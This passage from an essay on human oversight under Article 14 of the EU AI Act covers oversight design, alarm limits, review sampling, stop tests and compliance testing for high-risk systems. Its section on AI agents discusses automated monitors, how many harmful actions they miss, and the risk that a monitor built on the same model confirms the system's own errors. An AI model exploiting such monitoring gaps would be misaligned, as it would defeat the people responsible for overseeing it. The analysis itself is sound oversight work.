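One could argue that Article 14 requires case review because all these laws express the same principle, that a machine should not make the final decision about a person. On this view, Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, so courts should apply that principle when they interpret it. The passenger data ruling supports this argument, because the Court derived detailed duties from a short clause to protect people's rights. It might do the same with "effectively overseen", at least for a police or border system.

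But in the passenger data case, the legislators had already required a person to review each match, and the Court only worked out what this involved. Article 14(4) contains no comparable requirement. When the legislators want a person to examine a case, they usually say so, as they did for biometric matches in Article 14 itself and for suspensions in the Platform Work Directive, which they signed four months after the AI Act. They also chose different levels of review. Most of the rules in the table require a person to act beforehand only for a narrow class of serious outputs, and allow review on request for ordinary decisions. A general duty to review every output of every high-risk system would make much of this grading pointless.

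This second inference is stronger, but it has limits. The laws were negotiated separately and in different years, so differences in wording may be accidental. They also mostly address the organisation that makes the decision, while Article 14 addresses the provider, who cannot review individual loan applications. Article 14 also has to cover machinery as well as credit scoring, which is a good reason for it to use general language. Even the Platform Work Directive is mixed evidence, because it puts both the two-yearly evaluation and the human decision on suspensions under the heading of "human oversight", so the legislators did not think that oversight concerns only the system as a whole.

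These laws support reading Article 14 as requiring providers to make case review possible, but not as imposing a general duty to review cases. An employer that has to reconsider a refused pay rise under the GDPR needs software that can show the case and accept a different result. If the software shows only averages, the employer can hardly use it lawfully for such decisions, and the provider will struggle to explain how anyone could override an output "in any particular situation". The argument for reviewing irreversible outputs beforehand comes from the purpose of Article 14(4)(d) itself, so it does not depend on these other laws.

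## How to set up and assess an oversight arrangement

An organisation should decide how people will oversee a system before anyone uses it, as Wojdyło also advises in the article for In Principle. The provider goes through the steps first and writes the resulting measures into the instructions for use. The deployer then repeats the steps for its own staff and customers, and can add measures. Judging by the headings DIN has published, the draft standard on human oversight follows a similar order: identifying the risk scenarios, working out how fast people would have to react, then selecting and documenting the measures.

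### Listing and sorting the outputs

The list should include every output that can affect someone, even if nobody would call it a decision. The credit system from the earlier example approves or refuses 20,000 applications a month, but it may also send an applicant a request for another payslip or move an application to the back of the queue. A short list is enough for a system with one kind of output, but a fuller one is worth the effort where the system can cause harm by not acting, for instance by failing to respond to an alarm.

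For each output, the organisation needs to know whether and until when it can undo the effect, how badly a mistake could hurt someone, and how soon the output takes effect. Most people whom the bank wrongly refuses can wait a week for a correction, but a few might lose a house in that week. Planning for the worst case therefore leads to heavier oversight than planning for the typical one. The bank could ask about deadlines on the application form and handle urgent applications separately.

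### Choosing the arrangement

It is usually better to choose an arrangement for each kind of output than one for the whole system:

| Can the organisation undo the effect? | Is there time for a person to look first? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Full case review of those outputs |
| No | No | Limits set in advance, aggregate monitoring, and a review of every incident |
| Yes, but a mistake matters to someone | Yes or no | Selected case review |
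| Yes, and a single output hardly matters | Yes or no | Command with aggregate monitoring |

The first row follows from the legal test for irreversible outputs under Article 14(4)(d). The table omits command-only oversight because the monitoring duties rule it out. The last row will rarely fit a system that makes decisions about people, but it might fit one that makes small adjustments to the pressure in a water network.

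AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, so it would choose full case review more often. Its guide treats human-in-command oversight as a level that must always be present. Reviewers miss so much that there is good reason not to follow the guide everywhere. However, a Spanish deployer that chooses a lighter arrangement should write down its reasons, because AESIA may be the authority that asks for them. The guide also lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, which gives the deployer too much freedom if the provider's instructions already set one.

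### Setting indicators and alarm limits

The bank might track its approval rate, the approval rates for particular groups, late payments, successful complaints, and how often reviewers overrule the system. It also needs an alarm limit for each measure, a value at which someone has to investigate.

Suppose the bank sets each limit two standard errors from the usual figure, a distance of about 0.7 percentage points for the approval rate. Chance alone will take an indicator past its limit in about one month in 20, so a bank with ten indicators should expect about six false alarms a year. With limits at three standard errors, it should expect about one every three years. But a fault would then have to stop about 208 applicants a month from getting loans before the approval rate reached its limit, compared with 139 at two standard errors.

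The tighter limit is probably better here, because noticing a fault sooner seems worth six unnecessary investigations a year. An organisation with hundreds of indicators might reasonably prefer the wider limit. In practice, both organisations should base their limits on past months' figures.

Alarms can also fail because the monitoring tools do, for example when data arrive late. *Keeping an Eye on AI* contains a template for documenting oversight, in which organisations record how these tools might fail. The organisation should also record who receives each alarm and how soon they must respond.

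### Choosing the cases and sizing the review

Reviewers should read the cases that people contest, those that trigger an alert, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is the easiest to cut when money is short, but it is the only one that can reveal a fault nobody has complained about or thought to track.

The table shows what different amounts of review would cost the bank, assuming a file takes ten minutes to read, a full-time reviewer reads for 140 hours a month, and an hour costs €40.

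| What people read each month | Files | Hours | Full-time reviewers | Cost per application received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusals, if reviewers notice every faulty case | 601 | 100 | 0.7 | €0.20 |
| Random refusals, if they notice half | 1,203 | 200 | 1.4 | €0.40 |
| All refusals | 8,040 | 1,340 | 9.6 | €2.68 |
| All applications | 20,000 | 3,333 | 23.8 | €6.67 |

The sample of 601 has a 95% chance of including at least one person whom the payslip fault wrongly refused. If reviewers notice only half the faulty cases, the share of refusals they would recognise as faulty drops from about 0.5% to 0.25%, and the sample has to double.

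These figures make proportionality easier to judge. A bank that lends thousands of euros at a time could hardly call 40 cents an application disproportionate. It could probably afford €6.67 too, so cost is a fairly weak argument against full case review. A better argument is that 24 people reading 20,000 mostly unremarkable files would soon stop reading them properly. But €6.67 an application would be a lot for a council that uses AI to award €50 grants for school supplies.

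The bank can reduce review time much further by choosing files well. In the earlier example, 200 applicants a month had foreign payslips, and the system refused 120 of them, 40 wrongly. If the bank samples this group separately, eight refusals give a 95% chance of including a wrong one. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong refusals, 17 files are enough to give the same chance of catching one, and reviewing them takes less than three hours. But it is hard to know which groups to sample. Reviewing 17 files from each of 20 groups would take about 57 hours, still much less than 200 hours, but would reliably reveal only faults at least as concentrated as this one.

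To limit what sampling misses, the EDPS recommends that organisations use samples that represent different groups, review more where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and be open about how they choose cases. Reviewers' findings should also lead to changes in the system and in training. If a bank corrects the three wrong refusals in its sample but doesn't fix the payslip software, the same error can recur in cases nobody reviews.

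### Naming the overseers

Overseers need competence, time and authority. AESIA recommends a governance structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. It also recommends training everyone who works with the system and evaluating what they have learnt. In a small firm, this might mean one trained person who can consult a lawyer. A hospital would need more people, because a doctor who can recognise a dangerous dose probably cannot diagnose a fault in the software.

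Good training shows people real failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It also wants overseers to know which kind of mistake is worse in their work. Where speed matters little, the organisation can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. This takes longer but makes the output less likely to influence them.

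To find faults in a system, it is better to have one person read each file and cover more files than to have two people read each one. Suppose two people read each file independently and each notices half the errors, so that together they notice three quarters. To have a 95% chance of noticing the payslip fault, they would each need to read 802 refusals, which would take 267 hours in total. With one reader per file, it would take 200 hours. A second reader is more useful for protecting an individual from a serious mistake, such as a wrongful expulsion.

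Two overseers can also rely on each other too much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies its template to a hiring system and finds that designating two overseers risks leaving neither feeling responsible. The instructions should therefore name the person who decides.

### Testing the stop function

Whatever the level of oversight, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan for resuming the process. The plan matters because people hesitate to stop a system when doing so would cause serious disruption. If the bank stops its system for one working day, about 950 applications pile up. Even at ten minutes each, processing them by hand would take about 159 hours, or a day's work for 20 people.

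A partial stop would be easier to use. The bank could let approvals continue and hold only refusals, which would leave about 64 hours of work a day. This suits a fault that causes wrong refusals, but if the system is approving people who cannot repay, the bank has to hold the approvals instead.

The lighter test, a rehearsal on a copy of the system, is cheap and safe. But it won't reveal problems such as the only person with the password being on holiday, which a live test on a quiet morning might. The bank should measure the time from the alarm to the last output and check what happens to half-finished applications. Where stopping the live system could hurt someone, the rehearsal has to be enough.

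### Keeping records and setting dates for revision

For each case that a person reviews, AESIA wants the system to record what the system proposed or did and what the person finally decided. Calculating how often reviewers overrule the system requires both records. AESIA also expects deployers to have documentation of the system's level of autonomy and the procedure for overseeing it.

Deciding when reviewers should give reasons is harder. Writing a reason for every case slows them down, but a record without reasons can't show whether anyone thought about the file. Asking for a reason only when the reviewer overrules the system is probably the worst option, because it discourages overruling. Asking for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrules the output, perhaps naming the document that settled the matter, avoids this.

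The oversight arrangement needs scheduled reviews. A yearly review may be enough for a stable system, but one that retrains every month needs more frequent reviews. The organisation should also review the arrangement after a serious fault, a change of overseer or a new version. AESIA specifically mentions new versions of the data as well as of the model, which is sensible because a bank that starts lending to students has changed its system's task without changing the software.

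### Three systems compared

The pay-rise, exam and grid examples lead to quite different arrangements:

| | Pay rises | Exam monitor | Power-grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious output | Refusing a rise | Expelling a student | Cutting off a district |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with back pay, if they act soon | Not without an early resit | The power cut, but not harm to people |
| Time before the effect | Days | Minutes | A fraction of a second |
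| Arrangement | Selected case review | Full case review of expulsions | Limits set in advance, aggregate monitoring, and a review of every incident |
| Indicators | Refusals by sex, department and working hours | Flags per room and per hour | Disconnections and sensor faults |
| Cases a person reads | Contested refusals and a random sample | Every proposed expulsion | Planned disconnections beforehand, emergency ones afterwards |
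| Stop test | Decide one round of rises by hand | Use only human invigilators in a mock exam | Hand over to simpler equipment in a simulator |

The pay-rise column covers only the AI Act. The GDPR may currently require a person to take part in each refusal, even if Article 14 does not.

For the exam, the university could also review a sample of recordings that the system did not flag, to see whether it misses cheating. Leaving this check out seems acceptable, because missed cheating does not harm a student the way a false accusation does. For the grid, it is harder to decide how tight the controller's limits should be. If it may disconnect at most 5,000 households at once, a mistake affects fewer people, but the controller may be unable to prevent a larger blackout. Engineers can estimate both risks, and someone with the authority to answer for the result should choose between them.

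### Checklists and empirical tests

An assessor has to judge whether all this amounts to effective oversight, which the Act does not define. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been trained. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while someone measures whether they detect bad outputs and override the system when they should.

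A checklist takes few resources, but oversight can pass it without working. An empirical test can show whether the oversight works, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is unclear whether the organisation must repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could.

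For case review, a checklist leaves doubt because a list of training courses can't show whether reviewers notice half the errors or a tenth. The bank could test this by putting 20 refusals that it knows to be wrong among the files. If reviewers notice ten, their true rate is probably somewhere between 28% and 72%, which is a wide range but enough to rule out a tenth. If they notice half of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but reading those files would take 17 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

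AESIA similarly recommends that the provider build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, so that the deployer can check whether staff catch them. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

Airport security does the opposite. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images during ordinary screening and, according to the EDPS, immediately shows screeners what they caught or missed. People behave more naturally when they don't know they are being tested, so this method should give a more accurate result. A bank could safely get most of this benefit by adding invented applicants to the review queue, since nobody would gain or lose a loan. A hospital should probably keep to AESIA's rule.

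Nobody has set a pass mark, and Baum and Laux note that it is hard to specify one without agreement on what is "safe enough". One way around this is to compare the share of errors reviewers notice in the test with the share assumed when designing the arrangement. If the bank sized its sample on the basis that reviewers notice half the errors, but the test shows they notice only a quarter, it needs to double the sample or improve the review.

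### What software may do for the overseer

Software can count outputs, compare them with limits, flag unusual cases, summarise logs and hold an action until someone approves it. Wojdyło argues that the overseer must still be aware of how the system operates, because oversight should bring human awareness to the machine's work, including its effects on people's dignity and rights. The Act requires natural persons to oversee the system, so a second AI system cannot be the overseer, however accurate it is.

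An accurate monitor often protects people better than a tired person does, which is a good reason to use one. But a person still has to decide what the monitor should check for, and a monitor built on the same model as the system may make the same mistakes. If both treat parental leave as unemployment, the monitor will confirm a wrong refusal.

The issue matters most for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual oversight models were designed for a classifier whose output goes to a person. An agent might instead take 30 actions to process one loan application, such as opening records, correcting an address and writing to an employer. At 20,000 applications a month, that makes 600,000 actions, which would take 10,000 hours to check at one minute each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting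 agents, which may need built-in restrictions before deployment.

The bank can still sort the actions by their effects. Opening a record changes nothing the applicant would notice, and a wrong address is easy to correct if the agent keeps the old one. But nobody can take back a letter that tells an employer about an employee's debts, so a person should approve it before the agent sends it.

For the rest, the bank will need an automated monitor, and people will have to review its alerts. Suppose that 600 of the 600,000 actions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 6,500 alerts a month, of which about 8% would involve harmful actions. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 545 hours a month, or four full-time reviewers. The bank could reduce the number of alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, but the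 monitor would then miss more than the 60 harmful actions it already misses.

Random sampling is little help in finding those 60, because someone would have to read about 30,000 unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of including one of them. It is more practical to plant harmful actions in a test environment and count how many the monitor flags.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes a condition called tracing, which requires that what a system did can be traced back to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. If the bank lets one program approve another's letters and only counts the approvals, it will struggle to name that person.

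### Signs of failure

The clearest warning sign is a review that never changes a decision. In the credit example, about 8% of refusals were wrong, so reviewers who notice half the errors should overrule about 4%, or 24 in a sample of 601. At that rate, a reviewer would overrule none of 20 files about 44% of the time by chance. The chance of overruling none of 100 files is below 2%, so an assessor who sees this should ask why.

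Reviewers may fail to correct a system because of pressure from their managers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this for fear of scrutiny from above. An assessor should therefore talk to reviewers without their managers present and ask whether they have targets for the number of files they close.

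High agreement is weaker evidence that reviewers aren't judging independently than no overrides at all. An audit of VioGén, which helps the Spanish police assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed it in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independently the officers judged. That may be so, but the bank's reviewers would agree with their system 96% of the time while doing a fairly good job.

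Alarms that never go off are suspicious if the limits are tight. With limits at two standard errors, ten independent indicators have only about a 0.2% chance of triggering no alarms in a year. At three standard errors, a year without alarms is normal. The simplest check is to enter a bad figure and see whether the right person gets the alert and acts on it.

Overseers should also be able to describe a recent fault, how it came to light and what the organisation changed. If they can't, they may be new or the system may be very reliable, so an assessor can ask what fault they would expect next and where they would see it. Whether they can answer will help show if they understand the system or have only signed the monthly report.

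Finally, the assessor can compare review times with the length of the files. A 2,500-word file takes about ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so if the logs record 601 such reviews in 20 hours, or about two minutes each, the reviewers cannot have read every file in full. Averages can hide this, because a few long reviews can offset hundreds that lasted seconds, and a file left open over lunch is logged as a long review. If reviewers take their time and still miss most planted errors, the file may not show them what they need.
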